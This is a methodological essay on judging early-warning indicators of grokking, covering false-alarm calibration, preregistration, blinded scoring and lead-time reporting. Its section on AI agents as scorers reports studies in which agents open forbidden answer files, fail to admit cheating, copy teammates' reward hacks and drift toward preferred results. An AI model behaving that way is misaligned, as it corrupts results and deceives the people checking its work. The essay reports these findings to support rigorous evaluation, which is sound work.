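Suppose an indicator is unrelated to grokking, and a researcher tests it on five runs that grok and five controls. There are 252 ways to choose five runs out of ten, so the chance that the five grokking runs get the five highest scores is 1 in 252, or 0.4%. The 864 analyses overlap a great deal, but if they were equivalent to 100 independent ones, the probability of at least one perfect result would be about 33%. Making each choice in turn because it seems to clean up the results has much the same effect as deliberately trying all 864.

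Changing the question can affect how well a model appears to perform more than changing a threshold does. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, give the example of predicting how widely a social media post will spread. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least 10 reposts can be almost 100% accurate, mainly because so few posts do. A model that predicts the number of reposts from the same data explains only about 35% of the variation.

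The choice of score can decide which indicator wins, so a researcher who chose it after seeing the results could declare either one the winner. Wang and colleagues compared their indicator with a much simpler measure, the total size of the network's weights. When they ranked 22 runs by the highest value each measure reached, weight size had an area under the ROC curve of 0.98 and their indicator had 0.41, worse than chance. They also compared the two as alarms, setting each threshold to give the same false-alarm rate on other runs. Their indicator then detected three of four transitions, with a median lead of 273.5 steps, and weight size detected none.

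### Setting the threshold on calibration runs

The threshold should come only from calibration runs, and the test runs should be scored once, at the end. *ILDR* follows part of this advice. It chose its threshold of 2.5 times baseline in a preliminary sweep on one separate seed and kept it fixed in every later experiment. But one seed is too few to estimate how often a threshold raises false alarms.

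A better method starts with a cap on the false-alarm rate, such as 5%. For each calibration control, the analyst finds the highest level that the indicator held for long enough to raise an alarm. With 20 controls, setting the threshold at the second-highest of these levels lets one control raise an alarm, a rate of 5%.

Unfortunately, this threshold will probably exceed the cap on new runs. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, show how to calculate the risk. If the threshold is the k-th lowest of n control levels, the probability that the true false-alarm rate is above the cap α is

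Σ C(n, j) (1 − α)^j α^(n − j), summed from j = k to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j controls out of n. For the second-highest of 20 levels, the probability is 74%. Moving the threshold up to the highest level reduces it to 36%. More data alone does not solve the problem. In simulations by Tong and colleagues with about 500 controls in each data set, thresholds that just met a 5% cap had a true rate above 5% about half the time.

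To be 95% sure of keeping the false-alarm rate under a 5% cap, the analyst needs at least 59 calibration controls and must set the threshold at the highest level among them, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. Howe also sets thresholds under a 5% cap and requires at least five controls on each side of every split, a minimum adopted after a fit with only one control proved useless. With five controls and no false alarms among them, the probability that the true rate is above 5% can still be as high as 77%.

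The calculation assumes that the calibration and test controls are independent and come from the same population. That assumption probably failed for Wang and colleagues, whose main rule raised no alarms in 11 controls from an older set of seeds but 6 in 12 controls from a fresh set. If both sets had the same false-alarm rate, the chance that all six alarms would fall in the fresh set is about 0.9%. The rule also caught none of the five transitions in the older set, so an analyst calibrating on that set would have wanted a lower threshold. Lowering it could not have removed any false alarms from the fresh set and might have added more.

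Researchers can reduce this risk by training all runs with the same program and randomly assigning seeds to calibration or testing. If an ordinary run and a control share a seed, they should go into the same group, because they also share their starting weights.

### A model registration

Hofman and colleagues propose registering a study in two stages. Before any training, researchers record the question, the outcome, the data, the measures of success and the baselines. Before testing, they add the details of the finished method, any changes to the plan, and whether they have already looked at the test data. This suits early-warning studies because researchers can first register how they will choose a threshold, then register the threshold itself after calibration.

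The example below is for an invented indicator of grokking on addition modulo 97. It relies on the finding by Nanda and colleagues that a network can learn such sums using a few frequencies. Each number has an embedding, a list of weights that represents it inside the network, and the indicator measures how much of the embeddings' pattern lies in a few frequencies:

F = squared size of the five strongest frequencies ÷ squared size of all frequencies

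| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Capability test | Accuracy on all sums left out of training, every 100 steps up to step 30,000 |
| Event criterion | At least 95% at five evaluations in a row, with the event at the first of the five |
| Indicator | F, calculated from the embeddings every 100 steps |
| Smoothing | Average of the latest five readings |
| Baseline | Average of F from step 500 to step 1,000 |
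| Threshold | The highest ratio of smoothed F to baseline that any calibration control held for three readings |
| Persistence | Three readings in a row above the threshold, with the alarm at the third |
| Alarms that count | The first alarm in each run. It is a hit only if it comes before the event, and any alarm in a control is false |
| Exclusions | Only runs that crash. An event before the baseline is complete counts as a miss |
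| Calibration runs | 20 ordinary runs and 59 controls that learn the same questions with random answers |
| Test runs | 30 ordinary runs and 60 controls with new seeds, scored once |
| Baselines to beat | Total weight size and training loss, each with a threshold from the same calibration controls |
| Failure | More than 6 false alarms, fewer than 20 hits, a median lead below 500 steps with misses counted as zero, or a baseline with at least as many hits and as long a median lead |

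An ordinary run with no event by step 30,000 is censored, so the researcher would report it separately. The limit of six false alarms allows for some chance variation, since a rule with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would exceed it in 60 controls only about 3% of the time.

Registering the wording of the conclusions in advance also helps. *Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes* (2026) did this in a test of whether language models improve forecasts by reading market notices. If more than half of an improvement came from occasions without notices, the protocol required the report to state that the notices' content could not explain the improvement. Researchers studying grokking could likewise commit to calling their indicator a detector, not a forecaster, if its median lead is too short.

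Filling in such a form can be harder than it looks. Hofman and colleagues watched six doctoral students use their template for the task of predicting depression from survey answers. Several needed reminders to commit to one choice instead of listing options they might try. When asked what they would do if the test result was disappointing, three described steps that involved going back to the test data.

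### Dated commits and public registries

Many machine-learning researchers register a plan by committing it to a code repository, which stores each version with a date and a fingerprint of its contents. Howe did this in a public repository before each set of test runs, without using an outside registry. The fingerprint shows whether a file has changed, but the date comes from the author's computer, and the author can alter it. If the author publishes the commit immediately, other people can copy it, which makes later changes easier to detect.

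A private commit is weaker evidence than a public one that a protocol was fixed in advance. The electricity study froze its protocol and computed a fingerprint on the researchers' own machines, and it describes this evidence as "local". The prices in its test period were already public, so readers have to trust the researchers' records that nobody had looked at those prices before the freeze.

A third-party registry prevents authors from changing the registered file or its date. According to *Registration and Preregistration FAQ’s*, a registration on the Open Science Framework (OSF) can never be edited or deleted. Authors can withdraw it, but some basic information stays online. They can also keep it private for up to four years, which would let a team register several rules and reveal only the one that worked. A public registration, or a list of all the team's registrations on the topic,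 would prevent that. The Center for Open Science, which runs OSF, set 16 November 2026 as the last day for creating new public projects there, but registrations continue as before.

A registry can't show that a team hadn't already trained the test runs in private, which is easy to do with small networks because they train quickly. A team could rule this out by registering a plan to take its test seeds from a future public lottery draw.

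### Reporting departures from the plan

*Best Laid Plans*, a guide for psychologists, reports that researchers seldom follow their registrations perfectly and that most deviations in psychology are reported unsystematically or not at all. Opus and Lu (2026) are unusually open about theirs in *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition*. They trained 64 networks to find out whether the weights of independently trained networks become more alike or more varied as the networks grok. They list seven deviations from their registration, six of which are in the table.

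| Registered plan | What they did | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Save each network when it first memorises and when it first generalises | Saved them 499 and 999 epochs late | The study compares different states from those planned |
| Run several controls, including a comparison with random-label networks at matched epochs | Did not run them | Continued training alone might explain a change |
| Check before the analysis how large a change the test could detect | Checked afterwards | The main test had no power to detect the changes they simulated |
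| Match up the networks' hidden units without changing what each network computes | Moved the weights but not the matching biases | The main measurement is invalid |
| Make control labels by relabelling the correct answers consistently | Gave each question an independent random label | A better control, because a network could have learned the registered labels |
| Estimate some results from 100 random subsets | Calculated every subset | An exact result instead of an estimate |

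The other deviation is that all 16 networks in the main analysis stopped training early, so the results don't describe networks long after grokking.

The registration also contained a mistake. It required two calculations of each overlap, at different numerical precision, to agree to within one part in a million, but ordinary rounding error was likely to be about 57 times larger. All 120 pairs of networks failed. Opus and Lu had committed their plan at 18:15 on 22 August 2026, before any network had finished training. They had the results at 02:59 the next morning and added a more suitable criterion at 06:54. Because they already knew the results, they labelled the new analysis exploratory and left the registered outcome as "undetermined". In one group, 11 of 16 networks had grokked and the plan required 12, so they left the group out of the overlap analysis and did not train the other five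 for longer.

Trying the whole analysis on a few calibration runs would probably have exposed the impossible tolerance, but it might not have caught the error with the biases. Opus and Lu had tested their program by scrambling a network and restoring it, but they used the same faulty function both times, so the network came back intact. Comparing the network's outputs before and after scrambling would have revealed the problem.

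*When and how to deviate from a preregistration* (2024) recommends judging each deviation by its effect on the validity of the conclusion and on the severity of the test, meaning how likely the test was to expose a false claim. By that standard, the random labels improved the study, since they made the control more valid without making any particular result easier to get. Replacing the failed tolerance after seeing the results made the test less severe, even though the new criterion was more sensible. OSF's guidance, *Updating Registrations*, allows updates only for unexpected anomalies or events outside the researchers' control.

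### Does registration stifle exploration?

Researchers usually find a new indicator by looking through training records for something interesting, and a fixed plan can hinder that search. One student in Hofman and colleagues' trial registered a method for filling in missing answers, later decided that another was better, but kept to the first because of the plan. Another objection is philosophical. As Rubin (2025) points out, neither statistics nor the philosophy of science has an agreed formal definition of the difference between confirmatory and exploratory analysis.

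Both objections are much weaker when researchers can train new runs. Researchers can then change the indicator as often as they like on the calibration runs, register the final version, and test it on new seeds. This requires only that the test runs played no part in choosing the rule, not a formal definition of exploration. The student could have switched to the better method and tested it on fresh data.

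In Howe's work on induction heads, the original forecast added a fixed number of steps to the alarm step, but the gap between alarm and event varied when Howe changed the learning rate or the batch size. Looking back over 80 runs, Howe found that the alarm usually came about 84% of the way to the event. Because that pattern was exploratory, Howe registered a new forecast that the event would come between 1.11 and 1.36 times the alarm step, then trained five more networks at a learning rate that none of the earlier runs had used. All five events fell within the range. If the range were right only half the time, the chance of this result would be about 3%, but if it were right 70% of the time, the chance would be about 17%.

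## Hiding outcomes from those who score the runs

A registered rule still leaves some decisions to the person who applies it. The registration for the invented indicator F excludes only runs that crash, and the indicator fails if more than 6 of the 60 test controls raise a false alarm. Suppose 7 do, but in one of them the disk filled up and the log has no readings for 400 steps before the alarm. If the researcher calls this a crash, the count falls to 6 of 59 and the indicator passes. That might be the right decision, but a researcher who knows the count has a reason to look for gaps only in those seven logs.

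Dating an alarm also leaves room for judgment. If a rule puts the alarm at the start of a sustained rise, someone has to decide where a slow, bumpy rise began. A scorer who knows that the network grokked at step 5,000 can choose between dating the alarm to step 4,600, which makes it a hit, and to step 5,100, which makes it a miss. Blinding hides each run's outcome from whoever makes these decisions. Howe, for example, both registered the induction-head rule and tested it blind.

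Physicists have used blind analysis for decades. In *Blind analysis*, MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015) recall that Richard Feynman and others noticed that new measurements of physical constants were often closer to published values than you would expect from their margins of error. This was probably because physicists searched harder for mistakes when a result looked wrong. Christensen quotes the essay's definition of blind analysis, in which researchers make every analytical decision and finish all debugging before they see the relevant results.

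One way to hide the outcomes of training runs is to shuffle the outcome labels among the runs before giving them to the analyst. The analyst can then test the whole scoring program, including the ROC curve, without learning whether the indicator works. The true labels replace the shuffled ones at the end. MacCoun and Perlmutter see two obstacles to wider use. The altered data must keep the features that the analysis needs, and researchers need a reason to adopt a method that may keep them from getting the result they want.

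### How much knowing the outcome distorts results

The most direct evidence comes from clinical trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors rated the same patients. *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences* (Holman, Head and colleagues, 2015) cites three analyses of such trials, in which a lack of blinding exaggerated the benefit of treatment by 27%, 36% and 68%.

Holman and colleagues also looked at evolutionary biology, where few experiments are blind. They matched blind experiments with similar unblinded ones. In 53 of the 83 pairs with usable results, the unblinded experiment found the larger effect. After adjusting for the number of authors, they estimated that effects were about 27% larger without blinding. The gap was 0.29 standard deviations, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 0.025 to 0.55. The unblinded experiments were also smaller, averaging 39 subjects rather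 than 66, and small studies often report larger effects for reasons unrelated to blinding.

Holman and colleagues' search of thousands of life-science papers gave weaker results. Exact p-values from 7,644 papers showed no clear difference between studies with and without blinding. In 12,710 papers, those without blinding had a higher share of significant results. Holman and colleagues put the difference at 1.2 extra significant results per paper, which seems too high. Their figure treats a coefficient of 0.12 as a proportion, but the model's intercept is 1.29, which is too large to be a proportion, so the coefficients are almost certainly log-odds. On that scale, the gap is 2 or 3 percentage points, or about 0.2 to 0.3 extra significant results per paper.

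These percentages don't apply to lead times in training runs. According to *Confirmation Bias in Studies of Nestmate Recognition*, a study of animal behaviour research, observers are most prone to bias when the variable is vague, hard to perceive or subjective, and when they have an interest in the result. A program that compares a number with a threshold avoids most of this bias, but a person who judges by eye when a rise occurred, or decides which logs are faulty, is still prone to it.

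### A workable procedure

Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* explains that blinding needs at least two parties, one who hides the outcomes and one who analyses the data. Here they are the custodian and the scorer.

1. The scorer registers the alarm rule and gives the custodian the program that computes the indicator.
2. The custodian trains the runs, computes the indicator and stores the outcomes where the scorer can't reach them.
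3. The custodian gives each run a random code, shuffles the order, and removes the settings and test accuracy from the logs.
4. The custodian releases the logs in blocks of 1,000 steps, continuing every run to the same final step. Before receiving the next block, the scorer records any alarm or fault in each run.
5. The scorer submits the final list of alarms and exclusions, and the custodian publishes a fingerprint of it.
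6. The custodian releases all the outcomes at once.

The blocks stop the scorer from using later readings to date an earlier alarm. Cutting each log just before its event would also do that, but the scorer could then infer the event time from the log's length. Cutting at a random step avoids this problem but wastes data. If a run has its event at step 5,000 and its log stops at step 2,000, the lack of an alarm by then can't be counted as a miss, because the alarm might still have come in time.

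The custodian should also keep the number of controls secret. A scorer who knows that half of 60 runs are controls, and has already raised 30 alarms, may hesitate to raise another. The custodian can also include a few logs twice under different codes to check whether the scorer treats them alike. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) used repeats in this way. Its blinded rater judged 1,885 pairs in three registered evaluations and always decided repeated comparisons the same way. Nobody examined an evaluation's results until all its votes had been cast.

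Once the scorer has seen the outcomes, those runs can't serve as a blind test again. *HydroJEV* (2026), a study of faults and cyber-attacks in water networks, therefore reused data from one round only for development in later rounds, and its analysis script would not overwrite its own output. In *Reproducibility and Leakage-Controlled Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models for Chronic Kidney Disease Classification* (2026), the test patients' labels had been visible during earlier development, so the paper describes its results as internal and says that confirming them would require new patients.

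A researcher working alone can use a program as custodian if it stores the outcomes where the researcher won't see them by accident.

### How outcomes leak

Removing test accuracy from a log doesn't remove every clue to the outcome.

| What the scorer can see | Why it gives away the outcome | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A file name such as "no_decay_seed7" | It identifies a control | Random codes and new file dates |
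| The weight-decay value | Zero usually means a control in studies like Xu's | Remove the value and use the same settings in both groups |
| Run length | Researchers may run controls for longer, to make sure nothing happens | The same final step for every run |
| Early stopping | If training stops once the network generalises, the last reading marks the event | Turn early stopping off |
| Extra checkpoints | Researchers save more of them around a change they want to study | One saving schedule for every run |

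Checkpoints can reveal when the event happened, even in a well-designed study. Opus and Lu planned to save each network when it first generalised, so the step number on that file would have given the time of the event.

Scorers can sometimes infer a setting even after it has been deleted from the run's records. For example, a scorer who sees an indicator based on weight size can often tell which runs used weight decay, unless both groups used the same amount.

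Disguised numbers can be easy to recognise. *JockeyBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models forecast horse races, replaced the names of data fields with meaningless codes and rescaled the numbers. Claude Opus 5 still identified past finishing positions, because each place occurred once per race. GPT-6 Astra reversed the rescaling by relying on the original values being whole numbers. A disguised column of test accuracy would have a similar weakness, because accuracy always changes by a whole number of test questions, so it is safer to leave the column out.

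Rescaling can also break the alarm rule. An indicator that rises from 2 to 5 has reached 2.5 times its baseline. Doubling every reading leaves that ratio unchanged, but adding 10 to every reading reduces it to 1.25, so the alarm no longer fires.

A program can search for obvious leaks before the scorer receives anything. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on scientific tasks, scanned every file, trace and event log that an agent could see. The scan was set to flag too much rather than too little. It produced 348 hits across seven tasks, and a human reader found that none was a real leak. For example, it flagged the phrase "ground truth", which agents had used for test cases they made up themselves. But a word search would not detect a pattern such as all the controls being longer than the other runs.

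Asking people to guess the outcomes can reveal leaks that nobody thought to search for. The guesser should be a second person who receives the same files without the indicator readings, because a good indicator would also lead to correct guesses. Someone tossing a coin for each of 40 runs would get 26 or more right about 4% of the time, so a score of 26 or more suggests a leak. A lower score is weaker evidence that there is no leak, because someone whom a leak helped to guess right 65% of the time would still score below 26 more than 40% of the time.

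The scorers should guess as well, after submitting their alarms, and give their reasons. A correct guess is fine if it was based on the indicator, but not if it was based on file size. *EthoCRED*, a guide to judging studies of how pollutants affect animal behaviour, advises that incomplete blinding does not automatically make a study unreliable. If some outcomes leaked, the researcher can still use the test by reporting the guesses and rescoring without those runs.

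### A secret test at LIGO

Hiding outcomes works when some of the runs contain real events. Physicists searching for gravitational waves had not yet detected one, so they hid a fake event in their data. The teams running the US LIGO detectors and their European partner, Virgo, let a few members secretly add signals during the 2009–2010 observing run. The number of added signals, which could have been zero, was recorded in a sealed envelope.

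On 16 September 2010, a strong signal appeared that looked like two dense stars or black holes merging. In LIGO's account, the teams calculated that noise would produce a signal like it about once in 7,000 years. They wrote a paper announcing the discovery and voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough. On 14 March 2011, in front of about 300 people, they opened the envelope and learned that the signal was fake.

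The test also revealed that the injection software used an outdated model of the signal and put a wrong sign in one detector's data. The wrong sign made the signal seem to come from another part of the sky. A custodian's programs need checking too, because one wrong line in the list that matches codes to runs could cause hits to be counted as misses.

Detecting one injected signal is weak evidence about the detection rate, since a search that catches only 5% of such signals would still have caught this one 5% of the time. A second search, for bursts of any shape, missed the same event (Hayama 2011). Noise would produce a similar event an estimated once every 3.27 years, which is more often than the search's limit of once every 8 years.

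A custodian could likewise hide artificial warnings in a few control logs, but would be less sure that they resembled real ones. LIGO's physicists could use general relativity to calculate the shape of a merger signal, but nobody has a comparable theory of what comes before a new capability. Planting fake signals can also make people doubt real ones. In LIGO's *New Territory*, a scientist recalls at first thinking the real detection in September 2015 was another secret test.

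### AI agents as scorers

AI agents (language models that can run programs and open files) can score hundreds of logs cheaply. An agent that can open the outcome files is not blind, even if its instructions forbid it to do so. An agent that happens to see the results is not blind either. In *ASIA* (2026), an agent built models of physical systems while its test scores appeared in a log. Its instructions were not to use the scores, but the paper concedes that they may have influenced its reasoning.

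*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents cheat on tasks that call for honest work but contain clues leading to the answers. One task asked an agent to work out where a photograph was taken, while the image's metadata pointed to a file containing the coordinates. Noticing the clue was allowed, but trying to read the file counted as cheating. Averaged over ten kinds of task, cheating rates ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7, and seven of the nine agents were above 45%. In one protein-design task, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's work, then opened the file in its next action.

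Other tests give much lower rates for some models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which averages results across 25 scenarios, reported in late 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. These rates depend heavily on the task, so they don't predict how often an agent would open an outcome file. Even at 0.8% per session, an agent that scored 500 logs in separate sessions would cheat in about four of them.

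Telling agents not to cheat helps only partly. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested this with 22 models on cybersecurity tasks. The strictest instructions cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more. Asking agents afterwards whether they cheated cannot replace checking which files they opened. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that models did not reliably admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time.

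Agents that score the runs shouldn't see each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, although they rarely cheated when working alone.

Agents can also drift towards a preferred answer without opening anything forbidden. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents opposing beliefs about questions such as whether immigration weakens support for the welfare state. Each agent fitted ten statistical models, looked at the results, and repeated this for ten rounds before choosing one model to report. The two sides got nearly identical results in the first round, but their results diverged as they saw more. They still disagreed when the researchers had scrambled the data to remove any real relationship, and when everyone had to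 estimate the same quantity. Independent AI reviewers found no major error in 86% of the reports, so reviewing the finished analysis would have missed most of this drift.

The evidence is mixed. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) also gave agents an anti-immigration belief, which changed their methods but not their average estimates or final verdicts. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) fixed the hypothesis and the quantity to estimate in advance, but the most sceptical agents and those most eager for confirmation still differed by 34 to 66 percentage points in how often they judged the hypothesis supported. Fixing the question in advance may therefore not be enough if an agent can see results while it still has choices to make.

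A more secure method is to have the agent write a scoring program without ever seeing the test runs. *HEP-Ex-Bench* (Novák, Zhao et al., 2026) did this with analyses of particle-physics data. An agent had up to 7.5 hours to develop a program on one public data set. The researchers then froze the program and ran it offline on simulated data sets with different true values, using 10 to 40 data sets depending on the task. An agent that only recalled the accepted mass of the Higgs boson, 125 GeV, would be wrong wherever the simulated mass was 115 GeV.

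Agents may also have memorized published grokking results. A program could place every alarm just before the step where published networks grokked, and seem accurate on similar runs. New seeds alone would not expose this, so the custodian also needs control runs with the same settings, or runs whose settings move grokking to a very different time.

### When blinding adds little

If a frozen program computes the indicator, raises the alarm, applies the exclusions and counts the hits, the person who starts it has nothing to decide, so hiding the outcomes from them would change nothing. Two people who run the program on the same files should get identical results, which is easy to check.

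Researchers claim that their analysis is free from bias more often than they demonstrate it. *Systematic Review*, a survey of 121 brain-imaging studies in anaesthetised rodents, found that 117 clearly had no blinding during data analysis. Many researchers argued that their analysis was free from bias because it was "fixed" or needed little input from the operator. The survey still rated the risk of bias as high in all 121 studies, mainly for lack of blinding during the experiments and the analysis.

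When a program scores training runs, people may still influence the results before it starts, by choosing which crashed runs to restart or replacing a log that looks odd. Nobody has to make those decisions if the training program restarts crashed runs automatically and sends every log to the scoring program. Otherwise, whoever makes them needs to be blinded.

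## Reporting detection, false alarms and lead time together

Once the custodian releases the outcomes, each run has up to two recorded steps, one for its alarm and one for its event. A report has to summarize these steps in a few figures, any one of which can look good even if the alarm is of little use. The grokking study by Wang and colleagues is a useful example because it reports several figures for the same runs, including unfavorable ones in its appendices.

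The indicator measures how badly a simple linear model reproduces recent changes in the network's outputs. It uses the probabilities that the network gives to the correct answers on 100 training examples, in windows of 500 steps. On the 5 test runs that grokked and the 12 controls, the main rule (10 times baseline in two windows in a row) detected 4 transitions with 6 false alarms. A looser rule (5 times baseline in one window) detected all 5 transitions with 11 false alarms. A stricter rule (20 times baseline) detected 2 transitions with 3 false alarms.

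The study reports these results as rates, such as 0.80 and 0.50. Counts are clearer with so few runs, because readers can see that a single grokking run changes the detection rate by 20 percentage points.

### What an area of 0.93 measures

The study's most impressive figure is an area under the ROC curve of 0.93, which seems hard to reconcile with false alarms in half the controls. The area is the share of pairs, each matching one grokking run with one control, in which the grokking run has the higher score. There are 5 × 12 = 60 such pairs, and an area of 0.933 corresponds to 56 of them.

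A ranking this good would allow a much better threshold than the main rule's. If no scores tie, exactly four pairs are in the wrong order. Any control that outscores the fourth-highest grokking run also outscores the fifth, which accounts for at least two of those pairs, so at most two controls can do it. A threshold set at the fourth-highest grokking run's score would therefore catch four of the five grokking runs with at most two false alarms. The main rule also caught four, but with six false alarms.

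The area under a curve through the three results could be at most 0.80, and joining the points with straight lines gives only 0.66. The 0.93 must therefore be based on a score that differs from the alarm rule, although the paper presents the three rules as different thresholds for one detector.

Timing probably explains much of the gap. The 0.93 comes from a single score for each whole run, which can include readings from after the network has grokked. In a subset of networks with a weight decay of 1, the indicator peaked at step 4,374 on average, about 1,000 steps after the average grokking step of 3,387. A peak that late helps identify runs that grokked but can't give advance warning.

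The choice of score also matters a great deal. Wang and colleagues ranked 22 runs by the indicator's highest value and got an area under the ROC curve of only 0.41. This is consistent with a pool of 9 grokking runs and 13 others, with 48 of 117 pairs in the right order. Networks without weight decay had the highest peaks, averaging 0.78 against 0.63 at a weight decay of 1, but did not grok in the time allowed. Comparing each run with its own baseline, as the alarm rule does, may correct for this.

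The area under the ROC curve also averages over thresholds that nobody would use. A developer who can tolerate false alarms in 5% of controls needs only the detection rate at the threshold that gives that false-alarm rate. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* showed that in ecology, too, the better of two indicators depended on the threshold. A report can reasonably include the area alongside the counts at the chosen threshold, but not in place of them.

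### Runs outside the main result

The main rule never fired on the older set of seeds. With that set included, the rule caught 4 of 10 transitions (40%) and raised false alarms in 6 of 23 controls (26%). Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the seeds, and they did not use the older set to adjust the threshold. But someone who saw only the fresh set would expect the rule to catch twice the share of transitions that it caught overall.

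A rule that needs two high windows of 500 steps each had little time to trigger on the networks excluded for generalising early. If even three of them were counted as misses, the detection rate would fall from 4 of 5 to 4 of 8. Developers have the least time to react to fast transitions, so a report should show how the alarm performed on them, in a separate row if necessary.

Some of the controls may be censored, meaning that they stopped before they would have generalised. Wang and colleagues mention that some networks without weight decay took more than 500,000 steps to do so. If one of the six false alarms came at step 4,000 of such a run, it would technically have been a warning almost half a million steps early, which is too early to plan around.

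### Lead time over every event

The main rule's median lead is 1,068 steps over its four hits and 574 over all five alarms in grokking runs. The paper also gives an interval for each median that comes from resampling the runs, which is enough to work out the individual leads. With so few runs, the ends of these intervals should be the shortest and longest leads. They are 142 and 2,426 steps for the four hits, and −226 and 2,426 for all five alarms. The middle value of the five is 574, and the remaining lead, x, follows from the median of the four hits:

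(574 + x) ÷ 2 = 1,068, so x = 1,562.

The five leads were therefore about 2,426, 1,562, 574, 142 and −226 steps. This list is more useful than either median because it shows that three of the five transitions came with at least 500 steps of warning, two with at least 1,000 and one with at least 2,000. A developer who needs 1,000 steps to prepare would have been ready for only two of the five transitions, even though the median lead over the hits is above 1,000.

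Reporting the median lead time over hits alone can make a worse alarm look better. Suppose a change to the rule makes it miss the two transitions with the shortest warnings, 142 and 574 steps, and no others. The rule now detects two transitions instead of four, but the median lead over its hits rises from 1,068 to 1,994 steps. If every miss or late alarm counts as a lead of zero, the median falls from 574 steps to zero.

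The US National Weather Service has faced the same choice with tornadoes. NOAA's *Severe weather warnings for tornadoes* explains that the Service's average lead time includes every tornado that had no warning. This matters a lot when misses are common. Glahn (2005) notes that before a new radar network arrived in the 1990s, the lead time was zero in 60% to 80% of cases, because the warning came only after someone reported the tornado, or never came.

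A single average lead time still can't show whether forecasters are warning of more tornadoes or warning of them sooner. If missed tornadoes count as zero minutes, warning of 3 in 10 tornadoes 20 minutes ahead gives an average of 6 minutes, and warning of 6 in 10, still 20 minutes ahead, doubles it to 12. *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* therefore tracks both the share of tornadoes with an advance warning and the mean lead time of those warnings. That mean lead time hardly changed from 1986 to 2011. Studies of training runs should likewise report both figures.

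If the published lead times are measured from the start of each 500-step window, the actual lead times are 500 steps shorter, because a live monitor can't issue a warning until the window ends. The main rule would then have given advance warning of three transitions instead of four, with a lead of only 74 steps for one of the three.

In the worst case, the lead time depends entirely on the analyst's settings. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (Mehendale and Chopra, 2026) tested an indicator of how closely each unit's weights follow a single wave, a pattern typical of networks that have learned modular addition. The alarm fires when the indicator is three standard deviations above its average over a baseline window at the start of training. The table shows the results for 15 small networks that grokked around step 12,500 and 5 controls with random labels.

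| Length of baseline window | Alarm before grokking | False alarms | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 steps | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 10,000 steps |
| 5,000 steps | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 7,500 steps |
| 10,000 steps | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 2,500 steps |

The window and the lead always add up to 12,500 steps, because the alarm nearly always fired as soon as the window ended. Someone who saw only the detection rate and the lead in the first row would think this was an excellent indicator. Mehendale and Chopra conclude that the indicator tracks training progress and isn't specific to grokking.

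### Detecting an event that has already begun

An alarm can correctly rank which runs will gain a capability first and still give almost no warning. Suppose three networks gain a capability at steps 3,000, 5,000 and 8,000, and an alarm fires 10 steps before each event. The order of the alarms matches the order of the events, but the alarm only detects a change that has already started.

In Howe's 30 induction-head networks, a threshold on the training loss ranked the events as accurately as the precursor did, but its median lead was 50 steps, compared with 975 for the precursor. Howe had registered a comparison of ranking alone, which came out as a tie, and now requires ranking and lead to be reported together.

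Wang and colleagues reported a similar case when they calculated their indicator from the network's raw outputs instead of its probabilities. The alarm fired in three of four grokking runs, each time after the network had grokked. A score for the whole run could still count these late alarms as correct detections.

Hospitals have the same problem with software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested a widely used model on about 77,000 hospital stays. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.62, counting predictions made until a patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. When they excluded predictions made after doctors had already recognised the illness, the area fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool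 for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’* (2024) explains that the model looked accurate once patients had received tests or treatment, when their doctors already suspected sepsis.

In training runs, a visible rise in test accuracy is the equivalent of the doctor's suspicion. Mehendale and Chopra date grokking to the step where accuracy on unseen sums reaches 95%. In their transformers, average accuracy was already 16% at 3,000 steps before that point and 82% at 500 steps before, compared with about 1% for guessing. An alarm with a lead of 500 steps would therefore add little to what a developer could already see from the accuracy curve. Reporting the test accuracy at the moment of each alarm would make this obvious.

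### Simple baselines

An indicator is worth the extra effort only if it outperforms something simpler on the same runs. Test accuracy is a strong baseline. In Mehendale and Chopra's 29 transformers that grokked, an alarm set to go off when test accuracy first reached 10% would have come very roughly 3,600 steps before accuracy reached 95%. It would also have gone off in at least two of the seven transformers that never grokked, since those two finished above 10%. Few indicators in the grokking literature do clearly better. The indicator that Wang and colleagues propose uses only training examples, so it could help where no good test of the capability exists.

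Even the training settings can serve as a baseline. All nine networks that Wang and colleagues trained with a weight decay of 1 grokked. Networks trained without weight decay answered, on average, about a third of unseen sums correctly after 6,000 steps. In these experiments, a developer could have predicted most of the outcomes before training began from the weight decay in the settings file.

This probably helps explain why plain weight size ranked the 22 runs so well, with 115 of 117 pairs in the right order. As an alarm, weight size detected none of four transitions, while the indicator detected three. But Wang and colleagues don't report how many false alarms the indicator raised on those test runs, so the three detections are hard to judge.

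The comparison may also have put weight size at a disadvantage. In networks with a weight decay of 1, weight size tended to be low when the indicator was high, so an alarm triggered by large weights could fail to go off as grokking approaches. Wang and colleagues accept that a fair comparison would need a threshold suited to each measure. Researchers can use calibration runs to choose the threshold and to decide whether the alarm should respond to high or low values.

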